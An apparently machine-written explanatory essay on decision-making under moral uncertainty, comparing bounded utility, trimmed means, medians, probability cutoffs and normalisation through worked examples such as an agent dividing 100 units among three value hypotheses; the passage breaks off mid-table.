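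The robot can also compromise with linear returns if a square gives enough reward under both functions. Suppose another square gives 0.7 points per turn under the left-hand function and 0.5 under the right-hand one. Its expected reward is about 0.60, more than the 0.501 for the left square, so the robot chooses it. But if a square gives 1.5 points under the likelier function and −0.1 under the other, its expected reward is about 0.70, and the robot goes there even though that square is harmful under the less likely function.

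The same is true when protecting an uncertain value requires only a small sacrifice. Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, describes a robot that loses 1 point for every turn before it reaches a flag and 100 points for running over a baby. It has learned that people value about one in six of the other objects in its way, each at a tenth of the baby's value. Its best route loses 9 points for time and runs over two unknown objects, for an expected loss of 9 + 10 × 2/6, or about 12.3 points. If the robot learns that people value one object in three, it will take a route that runs over only one, even though each object is still probably worthless.

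Hedging requires larger sacrifices when resources are scarce. In the comments on that post, Wei Dai objected that an AI that stays unsure forever could waste an astronomical amount on values people might have but don't. Armstrong replied that this known loss may be worth accepting to avoid the likely disaster of maximising the wrong thing, especially if human values have diminishing returns.

In the example, if A is true, giving B 43.9 units means the agent loses about 7% of the utility it could have had under u/(u + 10), but 44% if value is really linear. Because the loss depends so heavily on the curve, it seems wrong to choose a curve just because it yields a pleasant compromise.

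No choice of utility curve will help if the right hypothesis is missing. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong still defends averaging over possible utility functions but accepts that the problem remains when the agent has missed some key variables. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* is more pessimistic and withdraws its author's earlier claim that this kind of averaging solves even the statistical form of Goodhart's problem.

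### The case for a bound

One argument for bounded utility has nothing to do with moral uncertainty. The usual justification for maximising expected utility is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which derives it from four axioms about preferences. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) explains that standard versions of expected utility theory require utility to be bounded.

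The conflict arises when the axioms cover gambles with infinitely many possible results. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and if that takes n tosses, the prize is 2ⁿ happy lives. The chance of winning 2 lives is one half, the chance of winning 4 is one quarter, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected number of lives, so that number is infinite.

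The continuity axiom requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is worse than Y. Let X be the St Petersburg game and Z something terrible but finite. If the agent values every happy life equally, even a one-in-a-billion chance of playing the game has infinite expected value, so no such gamble is worse than Y. With bounded utility, the game has a finite expected value, so a small enough chance of playing it is worth very little.

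Unbounded utility can also lead an agent into a sure loss. Kosonen gives an example from the philosophers Russell and Isaacs. In it, Basic is the game above, and Plus is the same game with one extra happy life in every prize.

1. The agent starts with Plus. Once it knows its prize, it will be able to pay $100 to exchange the prize for a fresh ticket to Basic.
2. It will always accept, because any prize is finite and the ticket has infinite expected value.
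3. Before it learns the prize, it can pay $50 to keep Plus and receive no further offers.
4. It knows that otherwise it will end up with Basic and be $100 poorer. Plus is better than Basic for every sequence of tosses, so it pays the $50.

The agent has now paid for something it could have kept for free by refusing both offers. *Utilitarianism is irrational or self-undermining*, an online essay, argues that results like this are a problem for total utilitarians who maximise expected well-being, because either the axioms or the arguments for accepting them rule out their view.

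It is debatable how much such exotic games matter. Another well-known proof, by the philosopher Vann McGee, uses an infinite series of bets that together guarantee a loss. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, which argues for bounded utility, concedes that nobody has time to make infinitely many bets. The example with Plus needs only two offers, but it still requires someone who can award prizes of unlimited size.

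These arguments establish only that *some* bound exists, which is the bigger limitation for an agent facing hypothesis C. An agent whose utility is bounded at 10¹⁰⁰ satisfies the axioms and still gives C all 100 units.

In Kosonen's variation on Pascal's mugging, Satan offers to toss a coin. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth suffers excruciating pain for fifty years, and then Satan returns with the same offer. If it lands heads, he creates a thousand googolplex happy planets, where a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol (10¹⁰⁰) of zeros. The chance of getting heads even once in 20 million offers is one in a googolplex. Pascal accepts, and he and his descendants almost certainly face a billion years of torment. Kosonen notes that this can happen even if Pascal's utility is bounded, as long as the upper bound is very high and the lower bound very low.

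In the case of Satan's offer, maximising expected utility is overwhelmingly likely to work out worst, even over a billion years. This undermines another common defence of the policy, that it is overwhelmingly likely to work out best in the long run.

### What bounds cost

To restrain C, someone has to choose a low enough bound, and the allocation depends heavily on that choice. With a cap of 50 instead of 100, A gets 50 units and B gets almost all of the rest. With a cap of 500,000, A and C get 50 units each and B gets nothing. If we replace the 10 in u/(u + 10) with 1,000, the curve is nearly straight over the relevant range, so A gets about 99.65 units, C gets 0.35 and B again gets nothing. Nothing in the axioms or the hypotheses gives a reason to choose one of these numbers over another.

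As in Baker's example, enormous differences also stop mattering near the limit. In a case Kosonen takes from the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, a fair coin decides between some happy lives and some headaches:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | Many happy lives | One headache |
| Second | Very many more happy lives | Two headaches |

Suppose a happy life has a value of 1, a headache has a value of −0.001, and the agent uses u/(u + 10) with losses mirroring gains. Let "many" be a million and "very many more" be a trillion. The extra lives then raise utility by only about 0.00001, while the extra headache lowers it by about 0.0001. The agent chooses the first option, and gives up an even chance of nearly a trillion happy lives to avoid an even chance of one headache. (For similar reasons, a bounded agent sometimes has to prefer saving a large number of people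 for sure to saving any larger number with near certainty.)

Bounded utility also limits how bad an outcome can be. If the happy lives are replaced with miserable ones and the headaches with lollipops, the agent may accept vastly more miserable lives on heads in return for one more lollipop on tails. Few people would find that acceptable. Removing the lower bound would avoid this result, but a mugger could then get Pascal's wallet by threatening him instead of promising him a reward. A moral hypothesis on which some act is enormously wrong could also determine the choice again.

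If the bound applies to the value of the whole world, the agent's choices can depend on the distant past. Kosonen compares an option that gives many happy lives if humanity's past was great, which is likely, with one that gives a few happy lives if it was mediocre, which is unlikely. Suppose a great past is worth a million and has a probability of 90%, and a mediocre past is worth 10. Adding a million happy lives after a great past then increases expected utility by about 0.0000045, while adding 5 after a mediocre one increases it by 0.01. The agent therefore prefers the smaller, less likely benefit, because it adds more than 2,000 times as much expected utility.

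A reply in the online discussion *How do bounded utility functions work if you are uncertain* dismisses this sort of worry, arguing that estimating the utility of ancient Egypt is hopeless whether or not utility is bounded. But a bounded agent needs that estimate, whereas an agent that simply adds up happy lives doesn't, because the past is the same whatever it does and so cancels out when it compares its options.

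The agent could apply the curve only to the value it adds itself, as in the example with A, B and C. The result then depends on how the agent groups its choices. If it treats the 100 units as one decision, B gets 43.9 of them under u/(u + 10). If it allocates them one at a time and judges each unit by itself, a unit is worth about 0.055 for A and 0.036 for B, so A gets all 100. To protect B, the agent has to keep track of what it has already done for each hypothesis.

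Bounds can also conflict with everyone's interests. The *ex ante Pareto* principle holds that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone and better for some, it is better overall. Kosonen proves that total utilitarianism combined with a bounded utility function violates this principle.

For example, suppose that 100 people will either get 1 unit of well-being each for certain, or all get 3 units or nothing depending on a single coin toss. The toss gives each person an expected 1.5 units, so it is better for everybody. But an agent that applies u/(u + 10) to the total scores the toss at about 0.48 and the sure thing at 0.91, so it picks the prospect that is worse for all of them. Caution on each person's behalf would not justify this choice, because the same curve applied to one person's well-being gives the toss 0.115 and the certain unit only 0.091.

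A parallel problem arises between hypotheses. Suppose a coin toss would either triple the agent's 100 units or destroy them. If the agent divides its units among projects in any fixed proportions, the toss raises the expected value of each project by half, according to the hypothesis that favours it. The bounded agent refuses the toss, because keeping the 100 units scores about 0.83 and the toss cannot score more than 0.5. This resembles Gustafsson's complaint that an agent who follows the most likely theory acts against every theory it takes seriously. A defender can answer that a hypothesis about how good outcomes are need not be a hypothesis about risk, because knowing that one outcome is three times as good as another isn't enough to determine what an even chance of the better one is worth.

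This weakens one of utilitarianism's usual defences, because utilitarians often appeal to ex ante Pareto against views that prioritise the worse off or equality. Still, Kosonen doesn't think the principle favours ignoring tiny probabilities over bounding utility, since ignoring them also violates it.

### Being unsure whether value is bounded

Suppose an agent accepts all these drawbacks but isn't certain that value is bounded. In *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues that this doubt is enough to make the agent behave as a fanatic. For example, someone may want as many apples as possible but not know whether the world can hold only 100 trillion or an unlimited number. They will care mostly about the second possibility because far more apples are at stake.

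The fuller argument gives the agent 50% credence that value is bounded and offers it three options:

- *Modest*: 50,000 units of value if value is bounded.
- *Large*: 10 billion units if value is unbounded.
- *Long shot*: a one-in-a-googol chance of infinite value if value is unbounded.

Large seems better than Modest, since it offers far more value with the same probability. If value is unbounded and the agent maximises expected value, Long shot is better than Large. So Long shot is better than Modest, unless the agent gives up transitivity, the requirement that rankings carry over from one comparison to the next, so that whatever beats Large also beats everything Large beats. Bentham's Bulldog extends this argument to agents who think fanaticism has only a one-in-10-billion chance of being right.

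In the 100-unit example, even a small credence that value is linear can remove the effect of a bound. Suppose the agent has 99% credence that value under each hypothesis follows a bounded curve and 1% credence that it is linear. The curve is 10u/(u + 10), so very small amounts count almost the same on both views. C then gets about 75 of the 100 units. If the agent's credence in linearity is 10%, C gets all of them.

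A commenter on *When Goodharting is optimal* raised a similar worry about Armstrong's proposal, that if an agent averages over several rates of diminishing returns, the slowest will probably dominate. The reply was to rescale the candidates before averaging.

One response is to question whether such comparisons make sense. Michael O'Connor, commenting on the post, objects that the argument treats value as countable, like apples, on one scale that applies to every theory. He sees no reason to accept this. Bentham's Bulldog answers that the argument requires only that some outcome under one theory be clearly better than some outcome under another, not that the theories share units. But calling 10 billion units under an unbounded theory better than 50,000 under a bounded one is already an intertheoretic comparison. Bentham's Bulldog also doubts that the argument would work between deontology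 and consequentialism, because they value fundamentally different kinds of things. If so, the argument applies only among theories that share a scale.

An agent can also accept the first comparison and reject the second. If its own utility is bounded, it can apply the same curve to the value it would get if value is unbounded. With u/(u + 10), Large scores 0.5, Modest scores just below 0.5, and Long shot scores close to 0. The agent's preferences are transitive, and it doesn't have to prefer Modest to Large.

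Bentham's Bulldog would presumably object that the agent is also unsure about this attitude to risk. In a second version of the argument, the prizes depend on whether the right theory tells people to maximise unbounded expected utility. This again raises Baker's question of whether an agent may act on its bounded rule without also hedging over rules. The bounded agent can refuse to hedge, or it can hedge under another bound. In either case, it needs a reason to treat the bound as more than just one opinion among others about how to handle risk.

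### Measuring stakes by desire

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, suggests where such a reason might come from. Ordinary decision theory uses an agent's own preferences, whereas the expected choiceworthiness rule uses values taken directly from moral theories. Makins would replace the choiceworthiness a theory assigns to an option with how strongly the agent would desire that option if the theory were true, and leave the rest of the rule unchanged.

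Makins gives the example of a lottery winner with 40% credence in a theory that scores a gift to a malaria charity at 1,000 and a gift to family at 10. The winner has 60% credence in a second theory, which scores the charity at 40 and the family at 60. The expected choiceworthiness is 424 for the charity and 40 for the family. But suppose that, even if the first theory were true, the winner would desire the charity gift at a strength of only 70 and the family gift at 50. If the winner's desires under the second theory match its scores, the credence-weighted totals are 52 for the charity and 56 for the family, so the winner gives the money to the family.

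In the 100-unit example, C gets everything only if the agent would desire a unit spent on C's project, if C were true, more than 600 times as much as it would desire a unit spent on A's project if A were true. Makins thinks instrumental rationality, which concerns how well people pursue the ends they have, doesn't require anyone to have such extreme desires. If an agent does have them, he finds it less troubling that they determine its choices.

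The proposal also covers theories that provide no numbers. The Ten Commandments don't specify how much worse lying is than coveting, but a person can still ask how much they would want to avoid a lie if the commandments were binding. Because all the desires belong to one person, they are already on a single scale. The philosopher Richard Bradley has argued that comparing desires across different suppositions is confused. Makins replies that we compare probabilities across suppositions without trouble, and that people readily say they would like a trip to the beach if it were sunny but not if it rained.

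B does no better than before unless the agent's desire diminishes with each additional unit. If the agent desires every unit equally, A still gets all 100 units when C's stakes are modest. So for agents with moderate desires, the proposal can satisfy the non-domination demand without satisfying the preservation demand.

The proposal also offers an answer to Bentham's Bulldog, since people can suppose that value is unbounded without having unbounded desires. Bentham's Bulldog objects that we might be wrong about what we care about most deeply. Some philosophers also hold that judging something to be right necessarily gives a person overriding motivation to do it. If they are correct, the agent's desires will follow a high-stakes theory, whatever it implies. Makins grants this, but replies that anyone who believes moral judgements motivate so strongly shouldn't be surprised when a high-stakes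 theory determines what to do.

The proposal is less helpful to someone who wants only to do what is right. If that person's desires exactly match each theory's scores, the formula gives the same answers as the expected choiceworthiness rule. The paperclip agent is in a similar position, because it has two hypotheses about what it is for but no desires of its own. Its designers would have to decide how strongly it should respond to each hypothesis, which returns them to the original question.

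## Discarding extreme or improbable hypotheses

A bounded curve limits how much a high-stakes hypothesis can contribute, but every hypothesis stays in the sum. The agent could instead leave some hypotheses out, much as statisticians do with outliers. One extreme measurement can greatly shift an average, so statisticians often drop the highest and lowest values or report the median. Szabo and colleagues, whose firefighter robot went to the right-hand room because of a hypothesis with 1% credence, adapt both methods to hypotheses with unequal credences.

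### The trimmed mean and the median

The *k-trimmed mean* requires the agent to choose a number k, from 0 up to but not including 0.5. For each option separately, the agent then takes four steps:

1. List the hypotheses in order of the scores they give that option.
2. Starting from the lowest score, drop hypotheses one by one as long as their total credence is no more than k.
3. Do the same from the highest score downwards.
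4. Multiply each remaining score by its credence and add up the results.

The agent chooses the option with the highest total. If k is 0, this is the expected choiceworthiness rule. The agent can't drop part of a hypothesis, so it always keeps any hypothesis with more credence than k.

Suppose the robot uses k = 0.1. For the left room, deontology gives the lowest score, −10,000, and has a credence of only 0.01, so the robot drops it. The robot keeps utilitarianism, which has a credence of 0.99. The same happens for the right room. That leaves the utilitarian scores of −1 for left and −2 for right, so the robot goes left.

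The published definition and this worked example don't quite agree. The definition sets the credence of a dropped hypothesis to zero without scaling the others back up to 1, which would give −0.99 and −1.98. The robot goes left either way, but the discrepancy can matter, because an agent may drop more credence for one option than for another. Here is an example, again with k = 0.1:

| Hypothesis | Credence | Option P | Option Q |
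|---|---|---|---|
| First | 46% | 10 | 8 |
| Second | 46% | 10 | 11 |
| Third | 8% | 0 | 9.5 |

The third hypothesis drops out for P, where its score is the lowest, but stays in for Q, where its score lies between the other two. Without rescaling, P gets 9.2 and Q wins with 9.5, but with rescaling, P gets 10 and wins. Subtracting 10 from every score in the table changes none of the differences between the options, yet without rescaling it would make P win. So rescaling is probably the better reading, and the calculations below use it.

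The *weighted highest median* trims as much as possible. An option's weighted median is the score with at most half of the agent's credence below it and at most half above it. If two scores qualify, the agent averages them. For the robot, the medians are again −1 for left and −2 for right, so it goes left.

### What the theorems establish

Theorem 14 states that the k-trimmed mean is not fanatical at k or any lower level, but is fanatical at every level above k. (The level is the most total credence that the hypotheses taking over may have.)

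To prove the first half, Szabo and colleagues start with an agent who is certain of one hypothesis, which scores one option at 1 and another at 0. They then add new hypotheses of any kind, with a total credence of at most k. The original hypothesis still has more than half of the credence, so the agent keeps it. Each new hypothesis lies above or below it in the list, and neither side has enough credence to stop the agent from dropping them all. The ranking of the two options therefore stays the same.

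The second half relies on the agent never dropping a hypothesis with credence above k, however extreme its scores. The proof combines any old hypotheses that remain into one, then spreads the new hypothesis's scores far enough apart to outweigh the combined one, as in the proof for the expected choiceworthiness rule. So with k = 0.1, a hypothesis with 10.1% credence can determine the agent's choice if its stakes are high enough.

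Theorem 15 states that the median is not fanatical at any level below 0.5. The proof begins with the same agent. As long as the new hypotheses together have less than half of the credence, every option's median score is its score under the original hypothesis.

Both proofs of non-fanaticism use a single starting point. From other starting points, an improbable hypothesis can still determine the choice, even under the median. Suppose an agent has 50% credence in each of two hypotheses. The first scores P at 0 and Q at 1,000, and the second scores P at 100 and Q at 0. The medians are 50 for P and 500 for Q, so the agent chooses Q. The agent then gives 1% credence to a third hypothesis, taken equally from the other two, which scores P at 101 and Q at −1. The medians become 100 and 0, and the agent switches to P. The third hypothesis changes the choice by tipping the balance of credence. Its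 stakes don't matter, since the medians would be the same if it scored P at a billion. This result is arguably compatible with the non-domination demand.

Szabo and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of the median's insensitivity to stakes. Any hypothesis with more than 50% credence determines the decision, however much is at stake under the others. In the earlier example of an agent with 49% credence that some animals have moral standing, the median permits the agent to harm them massively for a trivial human benefit. The trimmed mean with k = 0.1 keeps both hypotheses and rules out this harm.

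The median can also ignore large minorities when no hypothesis has a majority. Suppose three hypotheses each have a third of the credence. Under two of them, P scores 10 and Q scores 9. Under the third, P scores −1,000 and Q scores 9. The agent chooses P because its median score is 10, while Q's is 9. Szabo and colleagues suggest moderate trimming as a compromise and leave the choice of k to future work.

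### Dividing the 100 units

If the agent in the main example has to give all 100 units to one project, both rules choose A's project, which restrains C but gives B nothing. Under the median, A's project scores 100 and the others score 0. Under the trimmed mean with k = 0.1, A's project scores about 60, B's about 40 and C's 0.

B is still better off under the trimmed mean than under the median. The trimmed mean would choose B's project if a unit of it were worth a little over 1.5 times as much as a unit of A's, while the median would not choose it however high B's stakes were. Over many choices with varying stakes, B can therefore have some influence under the trimmed mean but none under the median.

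When the agent can divide the units, the median gives all of them to A. The trimmed mean gives almost all of them to A and just under 0.01 of a unit to C. C gets a share despite its 0.1% credence because trimming removes only extreme scores, and C's score is in the middle. That share makes C's project worth nearly 100, which puts C's score between B's score of 0 and A's score of nearly 100. If the agent gave C any more, C's score would be the highest and would be trimmed. The result is practically the same as under the cap at 100, with A's score acting as the cap.

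### Cutoffs and tiny probabilities

A simpler rule is a credence cutoff. The agent drops every hypothesis with credence below, say, 2%, scales up the remaining credences and maximises expected choiceworthiness. C drops out and A gets all 100 units. But if C's credence rose from 1.9% to 2.1%, its share would jump from 0 to 100 units. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) examines a chain argument that challenges any such threshold.

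The cutoff is one version of an old proposal to ignore tiny probabilities. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it as a response to the St Petersburg game. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) argues that we should discount very small probabilities to zero however much is at stake. In *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, Smith (2014) holds that this is permissible but not required.

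Kosonen reports three suggestions for where to put the threshold:

- The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within 24 hours, because reasonable people ignore that risk.
- The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying in a day.
- Monton treats 50 tails in a row as negligible, which puts his threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. He thinks each person may set their own.

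Pascal's credence in the mugger, one in 10 quadrillion, is below all three thresholds, so he can keep his wallet. Heiyau's one-in-a-million credence that insects are sentient is below the first two. But the robot's 1% credence in deontology and the 0.1% credence in C exceed all three. To restrain C, an agent would need a threshold more than ten times as high as Buffon's, and would then ignore many risks that people take seriously.

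One reply is that people should add up small risks before deciding whether to ignore them. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* applies this to seatbelts. The risk of dying on one 500-mile drive is small, but the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, and a policy of wearing a seatbelt addresses that total risk. But adding up risks over a lifetime gives no reason to take C more seriously. Each drive brings a new chance of a crash, whereas C is either true on every occasion or false on every occasion, so an agent with 0.1% credence in C still has 0.1% credence that C matters at some point in its life.

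### What an ignored possibility can hide

In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) argues that a threshold excludes too much, because an agent who ignores a possibility also ignores everything else about it. In one example, a doctor has an absolute duty not to kill patients but may ignore risks below 1 in 500,000. One vaccine has a 1-in-100-million chance of killing the patient. A second is a hundred times deadlier and no more effective. Both risks are below the threshold, so the doctor has no reason to prefer the safer vaccine.

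In the same way, if Jane had only 1% credence that animal welfare matters, that possibility would no longer give her a reason to choose the risotto. Trimming and the median have the same effect. The obvious fix is to use ignored possibilities to break ties, which Kosonen calls lexical discounting. Jane would then order the risotto and the doctor would use the safer vaccine.

But breaking ties helps only when the options are otherwise exactly equal. Barrington imagines a car fitted with a device that will set off the world's nuclear warheads if the car hits someone. If the chance of hitting someone is below the threshold, the driver is as willing to drive this car as a normal one. With a tie-breaking rule, the driver would prefer the normal car, but would still take the nuclear one if it had a slightly more comfortable seat.

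Ignoring a possibility also distorts other choices. In another of Barrington's examples, someone wants to play the trumpet but has promised not to while a housemate is home. The chance that he is home tonight is 1 in 365, which is low enough to ignore. A friend then offers to pay a billion dollars if the housemate is home, in return for a penny if he isn't. Someone who treats the 1-in-365 chance as zero will refuse this excellent bet.

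A similar problem arises with evidence about values. An agent that treats C as certainly false whenever it makes a choice will give up nothing to find out whether C is true. It should at least keep track of its real credence in C, so that any evidence it comes across can raise that credence above the cutoff.

### Splitting a hypothesis

Like following the most likely hypothesis, trimming and cutoffs have the drawback that the agent's choice can depend on how it counts its hypotheses. Suppose an agent has 85% credence in M and 15% in N. The first of two options scores 10 under M and 0 under N, and the second scores 0 under M and 100 under N. The agent then notices that N is really fifteen variants, each with 1% credence, that all agree about these two options.

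| Rule | Choice if N is one hypothesis | Choice if N is fifteen variants |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | Second | Second |
| Trimmed mean, k = 0.1 | Second | First |
| Cutoff at 2% | Second | First |
| Weighted median | First | First |

As a single hypothesis, N has too much credence for either the trimmed mean or the cutoff to drop it. After the split, the trimmed mean drops ten of the fifteen variants, which leaves N with only 5% credence, and the first option wins by about 9.4 to 5.6. The cutoff drops all fifteen variants, so N has no influence. Splitting N doesn't change the median, which depends only on the total credence in each score, but N had no influence on the median before the split either.

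Trimming weakens N only because N's variants give one option the lowest scores and the other the highest. If their scores fell between those of other hypotheses, trimming would keep them all, whereas a probability cutoff would drop them whatever their scores.

Extreme hypotheses can also survive trimming when credence is split among many of them. Suppose fifteen unrelated hypotheses have 1% credence each, and all of them imply that the second option is enormously valuable. The trimmed mean drops ten of them, but the other five can still determine the choice. The parameter k limits the total credence the agent can drop from each end, and the combined credence of many improbable, high-stakes hypotheses could easily exceed it.

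Barrington gives a case in which the change can't be blamed on a poor description, as it might be with the variants of N, which agree about the options. Two military commanders have an absolute duty not to kill civilians, but may ignore possibilities with a probability below 0.3%. Each wants to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of malfunctioning. If Boris's missile malfunctions, it will kill 100 people in one building, so he may not test it. If Doris's missile malfunctions, it will hit one of two buildings, killing either 99 people or 101, with a 0.2% chance of each. She may ignore both possibilities and test it. The possible outcomes of her test really are different, so she hasn't described her situation badly. The same would be true of Tracy, with her 98 versions of prioritarianism.

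### How should the agent count?

One answer is to count hypotheses as the same when they give the available options the same scores. Kosonen discusses a similar proposal for outcomes, which counts two outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other. Counting hypotheses by their scores merges the fifteen variants of N back into one, but it doesn't help Doris, or an agent whose variants give slightly different scores.

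It also makes the count depend on which options the agent is comparing, which can make the agent's choices cyclic. In Kosonen's example, a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and the agent ignores anything with a probability below 2%.

| Prospect | Number 1 | Number 2 | Numbers 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackpot | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Steady | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Mixed | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

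When the agent compares Jackpot with Steady, it has no reason to distinguish number 1 from number 2. Their combined probability of 2% is too high to ignore, so Jackpot wins with an expected $20 against $10. When the agent compares Steady with Mixed, only number 1 differs from the rest. The agent ignores it, and Steady wins by $10 to $1. When the agent compares Mixed with Jackpot, numbers 1 and 2 have different results from each other, so it considers them separately and ignores both, and Mixed wins by $1 to $0. The agent therefore prefers Jackpot to Steady, Steady to Mixed, and Mixed to Jackpot. It can avoid this cycle by comparing all three at once, but then it chooses Steady, although it would choose Jackpot if Mixed were not available.

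Another answer is to lower the threshold when the agent divides its hypotheses finely. An agent that spreads its credence evenly over a hundred hypotheses would have to do this, because each would get 1% and a 2% cutoff would discard them all. But the lower threshold lets improbable, high-stakes hypotheses back in.

Barrington shows how awkward this can be with a third commander, Morris, who may test his missile because its chance of malfunctioning is slightly less than 0.3%. Then he learns that a successful test will also win him one of a great many different prizes, each with a probability below the threshold. He has to lower the threshold to take any successful outcome into account. The chance of a malfunction then counts as well, so adding the prize makes the test impermissible.

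A more promising answer is for the agent to trim exactly 10% of its credence from each end of the list, removing only part of a hypothesis's credence if necessary. This resembles *tail discounting*, which Beckstead and Thomas describe and Kosonen discusses, and which ignores the best and worst ends of the range of possible outcomes. N's credence then falls from 15% to 5% whether or not the agent splits N, so the agent's choice no longer depends on how it counts hypotheses. However, N loses its influence in both cases.

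Trimming credence also fixes a different problem. The example below adapts one that Kosonen uses against ignoring improbable outcomes.

| Hypothesis | Credence | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 49% | 10 | 10 |
| W | 1% | 9 | 100 |
| X | 1% | 100 | 100 |
| Y | 49% | 0 | 0 |

The second option is at least as good under every hypothesis and much better under W. Yet the trimmed mean of Szabo and colleagues, with k = 0.1, ranks the first option higher, by about 5.04 to 5. The agent drops only X when scoring the first option, but drops both W and X when scoring the second, so Y's score of 0 gets a larger share of the remaining credence. If the agent instead removes exactly 10% of credence from each end, the second option scores higher, by about 5.13 to 5.11.

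Kosonen shows, however, that tail discounting violates the independence axiom, one of the four axioms behind expected utility theory. This axiom requires that if one prospect is better than another, it remains better when we mix each with the same chance of some third prospect. Suppose an agent removes 10% of the probability from each end. It prefers a 15% chance of 1,000 to a certain 10, because 5% of the chance of 1,000 survives. Now suppose the agent gets this choice only if a coin lands heads, and gets nothing otherwise. Before the toss, the gamble offers only a 7.5% chance of 1,000, which the agent ignores, so it prefers a plan to take the 10. It would pay a small fee before the toss to commit itself to the 10 and, if the coin landed heads, another fee to get out of the commitment, which would leave it worse off than if it had never paid.

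Barrington suggests a remedy designed for absolute duties. The agent calculates the total probability that an act will violate a duty, rules out any act for which this total is too high, and chooses the remaining act with the highest expected value. Boris and Doris then get the same answer, because each has a 0.4% chance of killing civilians, however many buildings are involved. The remedy is harder to apply to hypotheses such as A, B and C, because an allocation can serve each of them to any degree, so no single event counts as a violation whose probability the agent could calculate.

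## Rescaling hypotheses to equal spread, and a test with learning agents

Trimming and cutoffs restrain C by leaving something out of the calculation. An agent can instead keep every hypothesis and use *normalisation*, which rescales each hypothesis's scores so that all hypotheses have the same spread before any credences are applied. The agent then maximises expected choiceworthiness as usual.

The method is mainly meant for hypotheses that have no common scale. MacAskill and colleagues show that a common scale can be hard to find even for utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which are closely related. Suppose a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years of life each. Both theories imply that saving both women is twice as good as saving one. But we can't set an exchange rate between the theories by treating saving one woman as equally valuable on both, because the rate would then depend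 on the women's age. Suppose the prioritarian measures the value of a life by the square root of its length. If the women are 16, saving one adds √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism and 9 on utilitarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. If they are 64, saving one adds about 0.54 on prioritarianism and still adds 9 on utilitarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian units.

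### Equal range and equal variance

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed that the best available option should count as equally good under every hypothesis, and the worst as equally bad. If max(h) and min(h) are the highest and lowest scores that hypothesis h gives to any option, the rescaled score is

R(a, h) = (CW(a, h) − min(h)) / (max(h) − min(h))

so every hypothesis's scores run from 0 to 1. Here is an example from MacAskill and his co-authors, in which the agent has 50% credence in each of two hypotheses:

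| Option | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 1, rescaled | Hypothesis 2, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 9 | 90 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| R | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1 |

With the original numbers, R beats Q by 50 to 49.5 because Hypothesis 2's numbers happen to be ten times as large. After rescaling, Q wins with 0.9, and P and R get 0.5 each. That seems right, since Q is nearly as good as the best option under each hypothesis.

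Variance normalisation uses a different measure of spread. If mean(h) is the average score that h gives to the options and sd(h) is the standard deviation of those scores, the rescaled score is

V(a, h) = (CW(a, h) − mean(h)) / sd(h)

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. (If a hypothesis gives every option the same score, the agent can leave it alone, because it makes no difference to the choice.)

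Andrew Sepielli objected that Lockhart's rule is arbitrary, since one could instead equalise the gap between the best option and the average one. Lockhart replied that his rule is like counting every voter's ballot equally, however strongly the voters feel. MacAskill and colleagues agree with Sepielli that this analogy can't show how much is at stake under each theory, because theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. But they think a principle of *equal say* is a good guide when theories can't be compared. It requires equally probable hypotheses to have equal influence over a wide variety of decisions, and they argue that equal variance satisfies it and equal range does not.

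Suppose there are 100 options, and one hypothesis scores a single option at 1 and the rest at 0, while another scores half of them at 1 and half at 0. Both have a range of 1, but if the agent has to choose between two options picked at random, the choice has only a 2% chance of mattering under the first hypothesis, against about 50% under the second. Equalising the variance corrects for this, because the variance is half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly drawn options.

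### What rescaling does for A, B and C

When the agent must give all 100 units to one project, after range normalisation each hypothesis scores its own project at 1 and the others at 0. The weighted totals are 0.6 for A, 0.399 for B and 0.001 for C, so the agent chooses A. Variance normalisation gives the same ranking because the three sets of scores differ only in size.

The result is the same if the agent can split the 100 units among the three projects. There are 5,151 ways to do this in whole units, and each hypothesis's scores are spread over them in the same pattern. A unit is therefore worth most when spent on A, so A gets all 100.

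Rescaling therefore removes C's advantage of 10,000 to 1, and increasing C's stakes cannot restore it. Amplified theories gain no advantage either, because rescaling undoes the amplification.

B still gets nothing after rescaling, because value is still linear in resources. Rescaling can even remove influence that B had before. Under the unmodified rule, the agent sides with B whenever twice as much is at stake for B as for A. But if the agent rescales separately for each choice between two options, the gap between the options is the same size under every hypothesis that isn't indifferent, so the agent always chooses the option favored by hypotheses with more total credence.

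### An option nobody wants

Rescaling also makes the choice depend on which options happen to be available. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Abdullah, who runs a grant-making programme. He is unsure whether all sentient creatures have moral status or only humans do, and he has received four applications:

- cash transfers to poor communities
- leaflets promoting veganism
- eradicating a local disease that mostly affects humans but also harms some animals
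- migraine research that involves injecting rats with an enormous number of randomly chosen chemicals

Suppose his credence is 50% in each view. The last two columns below give the credence-weighted totals after range normalisation, with and without the rat research.

| Application | All-species view | Humans-only view | Total without rat research | Total with rat research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
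| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
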